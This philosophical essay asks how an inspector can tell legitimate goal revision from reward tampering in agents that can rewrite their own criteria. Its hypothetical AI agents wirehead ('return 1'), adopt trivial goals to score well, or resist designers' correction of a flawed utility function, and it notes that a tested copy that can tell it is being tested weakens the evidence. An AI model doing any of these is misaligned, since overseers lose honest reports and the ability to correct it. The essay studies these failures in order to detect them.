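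Felipe De Brigard tested whether people just prefer to stay where they are. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each of three versions to a different group of 24 students. When the story said that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, three of the 24 chose to be unplugged. Half did when it said that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and slightly more than half did when it said nothing about their real lives.

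De Brigard concluded that status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, could explain the refusals in Nozick's case. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still makes that argument and adds risk aversion to the explanation. The prison result is weak evidence for status quo bias, because someone who values reality highly may still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is harder to dismiss, since reality there came with a fortune. But as the philosopher Basil Smith objected, everyone who left the machine also lost all the people they had known.

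Weijers tried to balance the status quo by asking students to advise a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. 55% of the students recommended the machine, compared with the 16% who would have entered Nozick's. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributes 16 of the roughly 40 percentage points of difference to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to balancing the status quo. On these figures, status quo bias explains some of the change, but less than a third.

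The 2018 experiments also tested how much relationships matter. Of 140 American adults, 42% said it would be best for them to enter a machine for good. Weijers told another 101 people that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of this group said they should enter. Both groups knew the machine would supply enhanced versions of everyone they loved. The first group's greater reluctance suggests that many people won't accept a perfect impression of their loved ones in place of the real ones. But some respondents may have been thinking about their duties to their families, even though the question had told them to ignore those duties.

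*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) points out that Boris had been offered a much happier life in the machine, and that someone can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure. Rowland made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then recommended the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants couldn't call the two lives equal. It also notes that choosing reality meant giving up no happiness, so anyone who thought reality might matter even slightly had reason to pick it. Rowland had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, so the first objection seems less serious than the second. The study shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

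Hedonists can also reply, in an argument Bramble attributes to Matthew Silverstein, that we may want contact with reality only because people who want it tend to end up happier, which has strengthened the desire. Even if that is right, what we now want is contact with reality. The desire's history may help explain why we have it, but doesn't turn it into a desire for pleasant feelings.

### When the agent can change what it wants

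A desire-satisfaction theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Such theories seem to deal with the experience machine easily, because most people want real friends and real achievements, which the machine doesn't provide. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is one for these theories too.

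One of their two objections closely resembles the familiar one against hedonism. Bramble makes a similar point using the few people who wouldn't mind plugging into the experience machine. If they have no desire for contact with reality, a desire theory implies that the machine could be best for them, yet most of us feel that they are making a mistake. Nozick likewise wrote in 1989 that the connection to actuality matters whether or not we desire it. A defender of the desire theory can reply that we are just imposing our own wants on these people, and this reply isn't obviously wrong.

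Lowe and Stenberg's other objection bears directly on agents that revise their criteria. They ask whether someone who accepts a desire theory should want to form a desire to plug into the experience machine. The theory seems to recommend it, at least when the person's present desires are hard to satisfy, because the machine would fully satisfy the new one. Philosophers have also imagined a "desire machine", which leaves the world alone and changes a person's desires until they match it. It simulates nothing, so someone who comes out wanting a damp flat and a dull job really does have what they want.

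The desire machine shows why a criterion wholly about the world may still be bad. Suppose a warehouse robot replaces "get today's orders out" with "keep one pallet where it is". It can't meet the new aim by taping a picture to its camera, because the aim concerns the real pallet. If someone moved the pallet, the robot would notice and have to put it back. The new criterion passes the test of Ring and Orseau's box, but it is trivial, and the robot may have chosen it because it was easy. An inspector would have to examine the robot's reasons to find out.

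### Aims that are properly about oneself

A criterion can be legitimate without being about the outside world. Someone with chronic back pain may decide that their main goal this year is to be in less pain. An anxious person may take up meditation to be calm. Both aims are about the person's own states, and neither is suspect. A page of quotations headed *experience machine* includes Nozick's own 1989 remark that inner experiences matter too, and that we wouldn't plug into an "anesthetizing machine" either.

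Survey answers fit this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people accepted the experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that changes how people feel but leaves their perception of the world intact. A pill is also more familiar than the machine, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the increase came from the pill keeping people in touch with reality.

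Even when someone's aim is to change their own state, the measurement can change while the state stays the same. A patient with back pain might rate it each week on a form from 0 to 10. If they learn to write 2 where they used to write 7, but hurt as much as before, they have changed only the rating. An anxious person who tracks their anxiety with a heart-rate monitor might take a drug that slows the heart while their thoughts race as before. Neither person has got the relief they wanted.

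The remaining test is therefore whether a criterion that was meant to track something has stopped tracking it. An inspector first has to identify what the agent used the old criterion to track, such as fitness, the position of the diamonds or the agent's own pain. The inspector then asks what the agent would record if that thing were missing or got worse. If the agent still relies on the new criterion for information about that thing, but would record success regardless, the criterion no longer tracks it. This often happens in the narrow measurement channel, but an agent can also cause it by adopting a target that it would meet whatever happened.

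A new criterion can be an imperfect measure and still depend on the world. Resting heart rate is an imperfect guide to fitness, but if the walker switches to it, she will see it change after a winter on the sofa. She would meet a step target of zero however little she walked, so meeting it would give her no information about her fitness.

Pain relief can pass or fail, depending on how the person was using the pain. If the walker has a stress fracture and takes painkillers so that she can sleep, she gets the relief she wanted. If she takes the same tablets before a long walk, having always relied on pain in her foot to know when to stop, she loses her way of tracking the state of the bone. She could still walk safely on the tablets if she had another way to check the bone, such as a scan.

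## Examining the agent's reasons for the change

The warehouse robot that replaced "get today's orders out" with "keep one pallet where it is" may have had a good reason, such as unsafe shelving that would collapse if anyone moved the pallet. Or it may have chosen the new aim because nobody ever touches that pallet, so it could record a success every day. The new aim is the same in both cases, and only the robot's reason distinguishes legitimate revision from reward tampering.

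Here, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of something. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes such reasons from those that explain what people do. A man who wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire may jump into the canal. His belief explains the jump, but since there is no fire, he has no good reason to jump. If the canal is frozen, he has a good reason not to jump, but it can't influence him unless he notices the ice. Similarly, there may be excellent reasons for an agent to change its criterion, but the agent may have changed it for some other reason.

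### Reasons in the thing wanted and reasons in the wanting

Parfit also distinguishes between object-given and state-given reasons for wanting something. Object-given reasons come from facts about the thing you want, and state-given reasons come from facts about your wanting it, such as the benefits of doing so. Suppose a friend is in pain. You have reason to want the pain to stop because pain is bad, and because your friend could then enjoy life again. Both reasons are object-given, since they concern the end of the pain. Wanting the pain to stop may also be good in itself, and your sympathy may comfort your friend. These reasons are state-given, since they concern your wanting.

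A state-given reason is easy to confuse with an ordinary reason to want something as a means. Parfit describes a power-hungry politician who lies in the sun because a doctor has warned him that his health and career will suffer unless he learns to relax. He wants enjoyment only for its effects. His reason is still object-given, because the benefit comes from the enjoyment and not from wanting it.

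The walker who gave up fitness for chess could have had either sort of reason. She may have watched a game in the park and wanted to play like that. Or she may have realized that if she cared about chess instead, she wouldn't have to feel like a failure over her step count.

Parfit's account shows that we can't tell legitimate changes from tampering just by asking whether the agent's reasons are object-given or state-given. He thinks a state-given reason to have a desire is better regarded as an object-given reason to want to have it and to try to have it. Persson defends a similar view in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*. If a rich aunt offers her nephew money to love opera, he has a good reason to try, but no better reason than before to think opera worth loving. Changing one's own criterion, like trying to love opera, is something an agent does, so the benefits of having the new criterion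 can be good reasons for doing it.

### Being paid for an attitude

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check at midnight whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can keep it whether or not you drink the toxin.

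The million is harder to win than it sounds, because by the afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking will gain you nothing. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. You could give yourself a reason to drink by signing an agreement that hands everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't, or you could hire a hypnotist to plant the intention, but the contract forbids both. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, much as evidence constrains what we can believe.

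Philosophers disagree about why it is so hard to form the intention to drink the toxin. Semerani (2025) lists several explanations, including that state-given reasons aren't real reasons for intentions, and that people can't intend to do something they see no reason to do. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* argues that people can't intend an act if they expect that, when the time comes, they will have no motive that could explain doing it on purpose. Whichever explanation is right, the difficulty gives people some protection against adopting an attitude merely because having it brings a reward. A program that can rewrite its own criterion may lack this protection. Kavka's contract has to rule out using a hypnotist to produce the intention because hypnosis might work, and a line of code that sets the program's criterion directly would have the same effect.

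Philosophers call an incentive like the billionaire's a reason of the wrong kind. Another standard example is Pascal's argument that believing in God is a good bet. Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, points out that somebody convinced by evidence for God can simply believe, while somebody convinced only by the bet has to use indirect methods, such as taking the Eucharist and talking less about theology with atheist friends. The bet also doesn't make the belief more rational as a belief.

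Many philosophers have concluded that reasons of the wrong kind are just state-given reasons. Schroeder disagrees, using the example of someone deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. Their brother will ring this afternoon to say whether he will be there, which would make the trip worthwhile. The coming call is a good reason not to decide yet, but no reason to go or to stay at home. If their spouse needs to know now who will have the car, that is a good reason to decide now, but it also favours neither answer. These reasons are state-given, because they lie in the benefits of having or lacking an intention, yet people can act on them without tricks. It would be much harder to stay undecided about whether to wear clothes to one's own lecture because somebody had offered a thousand dollars for staying undecided.

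Schroeder considers the reply that holding off is itself an attitude, with reasons that bear on its own object. Even if this reply successfully defends the theory, an inspector would still have to allow for such cases. If the walker is training with a friend who has to book a hotel this week, she may sensibly settle on a ten-kilometre race now rather than keep the marathon as an option. She is responding to the benefits of having a settled aim, and nobody would accuse her of tampering.

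### The prospect of a better verdict

A narrower proposal is that an agent tampers when it adopts a new criterion for one particular state-given reason, which is that it expects to pass its own evaluation under the new criterion but fail under the old one.

This is a poor reason because a verdict is normally worth having for the information it provides. The walker can meet a target of zero whatever her fitness, so she has little reason to be pleased when she meets it.

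Under the proposal, a walker who lowers her target merely because she is tired of seeing that she has missed it is acting to change the verdict, while one who lowers it because of a stress fracture or a compulsion to count is not.

Choosing an aim partly because it is achievable is a less clear case. People often do this, and we usually consider it realistic.

### The desire machine

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) shows that a preference for achievable aims can lead to lethargy. The machine's users want whatever actually happens, so they lose all motive to act. Forrester thinks it is clear that nobody should enter the machine, and asks how this could be consistent with a theory on which well-being consists in satisfied desires.

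Judging a change of desire by the person's earlier desires makes almost every change look like a mistake, because people who stop wanting something also stop working for it. It implies that adults should never have given up what they wanted as children. Judging the change by the person's later desires avoids this problem, but then any new desire counts in its own favour. Suppose someone could come to want either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking. Whichever desire they acquired, they would prefer the future in which they had it, so the two are tied. It seems reasonable to break the tie in favour of woodworking because it is far easier to achieve, but by that standard the best desires are those already satisfied, which are exactly what the machine supplies.

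The mistake seems to be in the tie-break. Someone choosing between Mars and woodworking has a reason to be realistic because they want to get something done in a limited life and would waste years on an impossible project. Woodworking's ease matters only if woodworking is worth doing. The argument drops that condition and treats ease as an advantage in itself, which leaves a better verdict as the only reason for the change.

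Forrester considers the reply that a rational change should make a person's desires more coherent. For instance, they shouldn't want both a thing and its opposite, and they should want the means to their ends. On this view, the machine's changes would be too abrupt to count as a coherent extension of anyone's present desires. But an adult's desires aren't a coherent extension of a five-year-old's either, and somebody with no desires at all is coherent. Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. Observation can at least correct a coherent set of beliefs, but it is unclear what would play that role for desires.

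Forrester's own answer is that some desires are more fitting than others, because their objects are more worth wanting, and that satisfying a more fitting desire adds more to a person's well-being. With made-up numbers, ten satisfied desires with a fittingness of 0.1 each would add up to 1, while two with a fittingness of 0.8 each would add up to 1.6. The machine could therefore satisfy many more desires and still leave its user worse off. What is fitting can vary between individuals. Dog food, for example, is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. But anyone who accepts this answer has to give up the idea that a person's actual desires alone determine what is good for them. An earlier draft of the paper mentions that some defenders of that idea may prefer to accept that entering the machine is good for you and explain away the intuition that it isn't.

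Fittingness may be the right way to repair a theory of well-being, but it is an awkward test of whether a revision was legitimate, because the inspector would have to decide what is worth wanting. People can also adopt dull aims for good reasons. The agent's reason for the revision is a more practical test. Somebody who enters the machine in order to have satisfied desires is changing their criterion to get a favorable verdict, and we can recognize this without deciding whether woodworking or Mars is more worth wanting.

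### An addiction that can always be satisfied

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) gives an older example, in which someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire itself is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the injections feel neither good nor bad.

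Some theories of well-being add up all of a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, and subtract the unfulfilled ones. On these theories, an addictive drug makes your life better if it gives you a very strong desire that you fulfil every morning, because this outweighs your mild, lasting wish not to be an addict. Parfit finds this implausible. He considers leaving out any desire that the person would prefer not to have, but this has an absurd result. Someone in agony would prefer not to have their intense desire to be out of that state, so if we left that desire out, we would have to say that agony can't be bad for them.

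Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to stop, so on this view the drug makes your life worse.

This works because your view of the addiction as a whole is the same before and after the injection. A global preference is good evidence about a change only if the change did not alter that preference, and an agent that can edit its criteria might alter it. Suppose the drug also made you glad, whenever you looked back, that you had become an addict. Parfit discusses a milder version of this problem, in which somebody stays at home to read *King Lear* and never regrets it, but would never have regretted going to a party either. He suggests comparing how strong the preferences would be, so if the person would be very glad to have read the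 play and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the play made for a better evening. That comparison is sensible when gladness depends on how the evening went, but an agent that could set its own gladness could make any option come out ahead.

### Sour grapes and character planning

Even without any drug or machine, people adjust their wants to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster calls one form of this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes, calls them sour and stops wanting them. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster holds that this happens without the person's awareness, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. He contrasts these adaptive preferences with character planning, in which people recognize their limits and deliberately shape their wants to suit them. He thinks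 adaptive preferences of the sour grapes kind undermine autonomy and that character planning doesn't, or at least not in the same way.

The contrast is intuitive but hard to turn into a test. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of it in Elster's work and objects to each. Elster calls the sour grapes process "purely causal", but character planning presumably has causes too. He also describes sour grapes as happening behind the person's back, but most ordinary wants, such as the desire for food or sleep, form that way too.

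The remaining version is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about one's own preferences guide character planning. Colburn objects to this with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to have only obedient desires, and the second desire leads her to suppress the first without noticing. By this version she has planned her character, but few people would say she is more autonomous as a result.

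Colburn himself suggests that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that they have an explanation the person cannot be aware of. If the fox realized that he only thought the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them, he would find it hard to keep citing their sourness. A woman who switches from running to swimming because of her bad knees can give the full explanation and keep swimming. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues instead that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes don't. As Colburn explains this view, the fox changes his mind about these grapes without considering what makes grapes in general worth eating.

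Looking for covert influence helps us detect when somebody's stated reason isn't the real one, but we can't use it to judge whether the real one is good. The warehouse robot might write in its log that it was adopting the pallet aim because its expected score would rise to the maximum. It would be stating its reason openly and planning deliberately, but it would still be tampering. Meanwhile, somebody's taste in music may drift harmlessly for reasons they will never know.

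### Whether satisfaction is a reason of its own

In *Desire's Own Reasons*, Tooming offers a rival account that gives the agent's satisfaction a much more respectable role. Tooming distinguishes a desire being satisfied from a person being satisfied. If you want an ice cream and get one, your desire is satisfied, but you may still find the ice cream disappointing. On this view, a reason that properly belongs to a desire is one that explains why getting the desired thing would satisfy the person. For example, your reason for wanting a mushroom soup can be that it is warm and has dill in it.

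Tooming's main argument is that human desires work this way. Disappointment tends to weaken a desire, and a pleasant surprise strengthens it. Studies of food cravings have found that even imagining the result can affect a desire. Reasons of this sort also change what we want without the indirect methods that Pascal's wager requires. Tooming doubts that most people's desires respond in this way to whether a thing is good in some absolute sense.

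If this is right, "it would satisfy me" is an acceptable reason for a change, and in much of life that seems correct. A stamp collector who has come to find stamps boring doesn't need a loftier reason to stop. But satisfaction in Tooming's sense comes from encountering or imagining the thing, so someone can judge that she has succeeded without being satisfied. Tooming remarks that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres can be pleasant without being satisfying. The walker might meet her target of zero every day and feel flat about it, which would count against the change by Tooming's standard as well.

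The account has trouble with things we want but will never witness, such as a friend doing something we will never find out about. Tooming suggests that the satisfaction of people close to us can also give us reasons, but admits that this is speculative. A more serious limit for agents that revise themselves is that the standard depends on the agent not having adjusted its own satisfaction. If it could make itself satisfied with anything, its satisfaction would stop being evidence about what to want. An artificial agent may also have no such response at all.

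### When the benefits of a want are a good reason

Suppose a smoker takes a drug that stops the craving for cigarettes. The smoker's reason is state-given, because cigarettes still taste as good as before and the aim is only to be rid of the craving. Yet this is about as respectable as a change of desire can be, since the smoker already wanted healthy lungs and a bit more money, and the change serves those ends.

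This suggests that a state-given reason is acceptable if the benefit serves another end that the agent already has and that the change leaves alone. In practice, an inspector can remove "I would judge myself more successful" from the agent's reasons and see what remains. The smoker still has health and money as reasons, while the robot that chose its pallet because nobody touches it has no reasons left.

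Parfit describes a harder case, a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and wouldn't come to care however well informed she was. Theories that base all reasons on present desires imply that she has no reason to stop. Parfit thinks she does, because of the effects on her later well-being. If she took the drug anyway, she wouldn't be doing it for a better verdict, but an inspector who looked only at her existing ends might find nothing to justify it. Failing this test therefore shouldn't count as proof of tampering.

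A Stoic who trims his wants to avoid distress is a harder case, because distress often comes from the verdict that he is failing. A man who longs for promotion suffers partly because he keeps failing to get it. If he gives up the ambition so that he can sleep and be kinder to his children, the change serves ends he already has. If he only wants to stop feeling like a failure, he is closer to the walker who was tired of missing her target. One way to tell is to check whether he also loosens his hold on the wants he is fulfilling. Someone who values calm for its own sake has reason to do that, since he could lose those successes at any time. If he trims only the wants that are going badly, he is probably protecting his record of success.

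An agent may also have always wanted to think well of itself, in which case any flattering change would serve an existing end. It then helps to ask why the agent wants the better verdict. Parfit argues that a reason to want something as a means always depends on a further reason. A runner who cuts her target from ten kilometres to five may explain that constant failure was making her skip training, and that she will now run more. On that explanation, she wants the better verdict as a means to running more. If an agent can answer only that it would score higher, there is no further end to justify the change. Parfit holds that such chains of reasons must end in something worth wanting for its own sake, while his opponents hold that they end in a desire. The inspector doesn't need to settle this, provided that the chain includes a reason beyond the verdict itself.

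A reason that appeals to an end the agent already has may still not be enough to make the change legitimate. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would make a happy person abandon their goals, their career and the people they love, but would raise their experienced well-being over their lifetime. Most people already want to be happy, so the pill would serve an end they have. The essay argues that taking it could still be worse for someone who would prefer to honour their present attachments. The wish to be happier is a genuine reason to take the pill, but doing so would destroy most of the other things the person cared about.

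### Exposing a rationalisation

Agents don't always give their real reasons, and people are often sincere when they give false ones. Schroeder mentions that someone with an incentive to stay undecided could pay close attention to some of the evidence and try to ignore the rest. Someone can change a criterion in the same way. If the walker who has seen her flattering heart rate reads only articles about the faults of step counting, she can honestly list real faults, each a respectable reason for the change, without mentioning why she looked for them.

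The order of events is therefore good evidence, along with any record of what the agent read or tested and what it skipped. Elster noticed two other signs, which Colburn treats as tendencies rather than a definition. People with adaptive preferences tend to give up more than their circumstances require. They also tend to devalue what is out of reach, whereas character planning tends to raise the value of what is available. A runner with bad knees who says she has come to love swimming is more believable than one who says running was never worth doing.

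We can also look at what the agent does when the incentive changes. If the fox eats the grapes once somebody lowers the vine, he probably wasn't avoiding them because they were sour. This isn't conclusive, because the grapes may have ripened in the meantime. We can also check whether the agent accepts the same argument when it is unwelcome. If the walker thinks step counts are meaningless, she should still think so in a month when hers are excellent.

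If the agent is software, an inspector may be able to run this comparison directly. They could restore a copy of the agent from before the change and give it the same evidence about the two criteria, but alter its forecasts so that it expects a worse verdict under the new criterion. If the copy still makes the change, the prospect of a better verdict wasn't needed to produce it. If the copy keeps the old criterion, that prospect was probably needed. The result would be weaker evidence if the copy could tell that it was being tested.

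Finding a bad motive doesn't show that the new criterion is bad. The walker may have switched to heart rate because it made her look fitter and still be right that steps track fitness poorly, just as the man at the hotel could have a good reason that played no part in what he did. Her switch wasn't a reasoned revision when she made it, but she doesn't have to go back to counting steps. She can look at the evidence again, including the part she avoided, and keep the new measure if it holds up.

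## Measuring the change against the agent's earlier ends

Besides examining the walker's motive for switching to heart rate, an inspector can compare what she is likely to achieve with and without the switch. The obvious standard for this comparison is her earlier criterion, since she can't have adopted it to make the change look good.

An exact version of this comparison exists for artificial agents. In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues ask which agents would rewrite their own utility function if they could do so at any time. They find that the answer depends on which utility function the agent uses to score its future, and on whether it foresees that a rewrite will change its behaviour.

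### Three ways to score a rewrite

At each step of their model, the agent also selects the utility function it will use next, which may be its current one. Call its first function *u*₁, the one it selects at step 1 *u*₂, and so on. Let the history *h*₁ be everything that has happened in the world by the end of step 1, *h*₂ the history by the end of step 2, and so on. Each function gives a history a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to make later steps count for less.

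The three kinds of agent differ in the total they maximise and in the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that they expect to follow later. E stands for expected value.

| Agent | What it maximises | Policy it expects to choose its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …] | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …] | Its present policy |
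| Realistic | E[*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …] | Whatever policy it will have by then |

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the function it will have selected by then. If it selects a function that always returns 1, every score is 1 and the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ). This is the highest possible total, however badly the agent then behaves in the world (Theorem 14). The result also holds if the agent foresees how the rewrite will change its behaviour.

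The ignorant agent scores the future by its current function, but it expects to go on acting as it does now even if it rewrites that function. Two plans that differ only in a rewrite therefore get the same score (Theorem 15). The agent has no motive either to rewrite its function or to avoid rewriting it, so it could ruin itself by accident. Designers tend to build agents like this when they model the agent as separate from its environment and unable to affect its own workings.

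The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it foresees that changing the function would change how it acts. A successor that scores 1 whatever happens would have no reason to pursue what *u*₁ measures, so the rewrite scores poorly under *u*₁. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal under *u*₁, every policy it later gives itself will be too (Theorem 16). The proof works one step at a time, supposing that the agent is still acting optimally and considers a new policy that would do worse after some possible next observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, the new policy would lower its expected total, so an optimal agent wouldn't choose it. It might still accept a rewrite that didn't lower its expected total under *u*₁, such as one that made its calculations faster.

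The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent must optimise perfectly and know what each modification would do. Its beliefs and utility must not depend directly on whether it has modified itself, and nobody else can change its utility function. The guarantee covers only the course of action the agent actually follows, and it doesn't rule out an agent corrupting its evidence, as the chess player with the rigged sensor did.

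### A chess player with a faulty score

Suppose that Everitt and colleagues' chess player, which can switch its utility function to "return 1", can also fix a programming error in that function. The function was meant to score 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, but the error makes it score 1 for a draw too. For simplicity, each step is a whole game, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the calculation leaves out the game in which the agent makes the change. The discounted total of a steady average score is then ten times that average, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

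If the agent leaves its function alone, it wins 60% of its games and draws 30%. If it switches to "return 1", it stops trying, wins 10% and loses the rest. If it corrects the error, draws become worthless to it, so it takes more risks, winning 70% and drawing 10%. These percentages are invented, but they let us calculate each option's value under each function.

| Option | Value by the current function | Value by the corrected function | Value by the function it will then have |
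|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the function alone | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Switch to "return 1" | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct the error | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The hedonistic agent chooses by the last column and switches to "return 1". The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60% and drawing 30% however it changes its function, so it values all three options at 9. The realistic agent chooses by the current function and changes nothing.

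An inspector who uses the current function will easily catch the tampering, since switching to "return 1" lowers the value from 9 to 1. But correcting the error also lowers the value, from 9 to 8, even though the agent will win more games. This happens because the inspector treats the written criterion as if it were the end it was supposed to serve. The current function counts draws as successes, so an agent that gives up draws for wins appears to get worse.

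Allowing small losses and objecting only to large ones doesn't help. If the error had scored defeats as wins, the agent would have learned to lose on purpose and would have a value close to 10. An honest correction would then make it lose nearly all of that value, as measured by its current function.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified *u*₁. An agent that accepts correction needs a different design. If *u*₁ was only a starting point, meant to improve as the agent learned more, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

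*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines an incentive to tamper in a way that does not condemn this particular repair. It caps the value an agent can get after a change of goal at the value it would get by keeping the goal. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper. For the hedonistic chess player, the cap lowers "return 1" from 10 to 9, which removes its advantage, while the correction stays at 7. But this test detects only whether the agent would gain from a change. If the error had left some wins uncounted, a legitimate correction could raise the agent's score, and the cap would remove that gain too.

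### Whether a goal has any claim on an agent that drops it

One could object that the earlier criterion has no authority over an agent that no longer holds it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish between taking suitable means to one's ends and choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take suitable means, because the agent never neglects a goal it has at the time.

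In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal before she finishes unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On the first day she paints as she should, and on the second she stops, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and keeping the goal is necessary for that. The paper's answer is that she can't have failed at the goal by abandoning it while it was still hers.

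The critic seems right about Marian if what she wants on the first day is for the wall to end up blue. She is then scoring the second day by her present goal, as a realistic agent does. But people also pursue some aims only while they are interested. Someone who puts down a half-finished crossword hasn't done anything wrong, and pressing a button to stay interested would be odd. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that this looser attachment is hard to formalise. An agent that scores each step by whatever goal it has at that step would want to give itself easy goals immediately, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan replied that the paper claims only that dropping a goal wouldn't be irrational, and doesn't predict what agents will do.

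How much the comparison counts therefore depends on how the agent held its earlier end. If the walker took up fitness as a hobby, to continue while it was fun, she loses little that she cared about by moving to chess. If she had promised herself to stay mobile into old age, the same move defeats something she wanted for the future and needs a better explanation.

### Scoring by the purpose of the old criterion

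The purpose behind the old criterion is a better standard here too, because it separates correction from tampering. If the chess player's function was supposed to reward only wins, correcting the error raises its value from 6 to 7, while switching to "return 1" lowers it to 1.

However, whether the correction is an improvement depends on what the purpose was. Let *d* be the value that a draw was supposed to have, between 0 and 1. Leaving the function alone is worth 6 + 3*d*, and correcting it is worth 7 + *d*, so the correction is an improvement only if *d* is less than one half. Tournaments normally award half a point for a draw, which makes both options worth 7.5, so the correction gains nothing. If the agent was playing a match in which a draw was enough to keep its title, the supposedly mistaken function was closer to the real aim than the corrected one.

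"Return 1" is worth 1 whatever the value of *d*, because the agent no longer draws any games. Leaving the function alone is always worth at least 6, so an inspector can identify the tampering without knowing what a draw was worth. The inspector does need to know that value to approve the correction.

When the purpose is uncertain, it makes sense to score the change under each reading the evidence allows. A change that does worse under all of them didn't serve the earlier end, although it might still be legitimate if the agent openly gave that end up. If the results differ between readings, the inspector needs more evidence about the purpose. For the chess player, this could include the designer's notes, the rules of the event it was built for and any complaints about earlier draws. The inspector should choose the readings before scoring the change, since it is easy to find a purpose that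 favours a change one already likes.

### When the agent comes to understand its goal differently

Even a carefully written purpose can become hard to interpret. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, considers goals that use obsolete scientific terms, such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Nobody can achieve such a goal as its writers understood it, and reinterpreting it in light of modern chemistry means working out what they would have wanted if they had known it. Totschnig compares this problem to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution.

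These cases are part of a larger debate about whether a rational agent can change its final goal, the one it pursues for no further purpose. Many writers on AI think it can't. They argue that an agent judges every action by its final goal, and that changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent will always keep it. Totschnig calls this the finality argument, and Theorem 16 is a related formal result. Defenders of the argument accept that people reorient their lives, but say this is because human minds are a muddle of instincts and influences and never had a single final goal.

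Totschnig replies that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world in two ways. The first concerns what the goal means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole universe into them. Totschnig takes up Steve Petersen's question of whether something is still a paper clip once there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If the AI decides that it isn't, it will stop long before using up the universe. Petersen thought a designer might avoid the question by specifying the objects' alloy, shape and size but not their purpose. Totschnig doubts this, because technical terms also rest on theories that could turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second.

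The other way concerns whether the goal is worth pursuing. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal is worth pursuing because of some value it serves. The AI would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised, and might reject the one its makers gave it.

The argument about meaning is the stronger of the two. If an agent's goal rests on a false theory, the agent has to reinterpret or replace the goal, and scoring the replacement by the old wording makes no sense. The argument about validity needs the further assumption that the agent cares about justifying its goals. An AI could understand that people expect goals to have some justification and still go on making paper clips, because that understanding doesn't have to motivate it. Totschnig calls this part of the argument incontrovertible, which seems too confident,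 but the argument does show how an agent that cares about justification could rationally change its final goal.

Reinterpretation can also hide tampering. The warehouse robot might claim that "get today's orders out" had always meant "keep one pallet where it is". An inspector can ask what the robot learned to reach this reading, and whether its makers would recognise that reading as their goal if they had learned the same thing. A chemist who discovers that there is no phlogiston has a reason to reinterpret an old instruction, but nothing about pallets gives the robot a similar reason.

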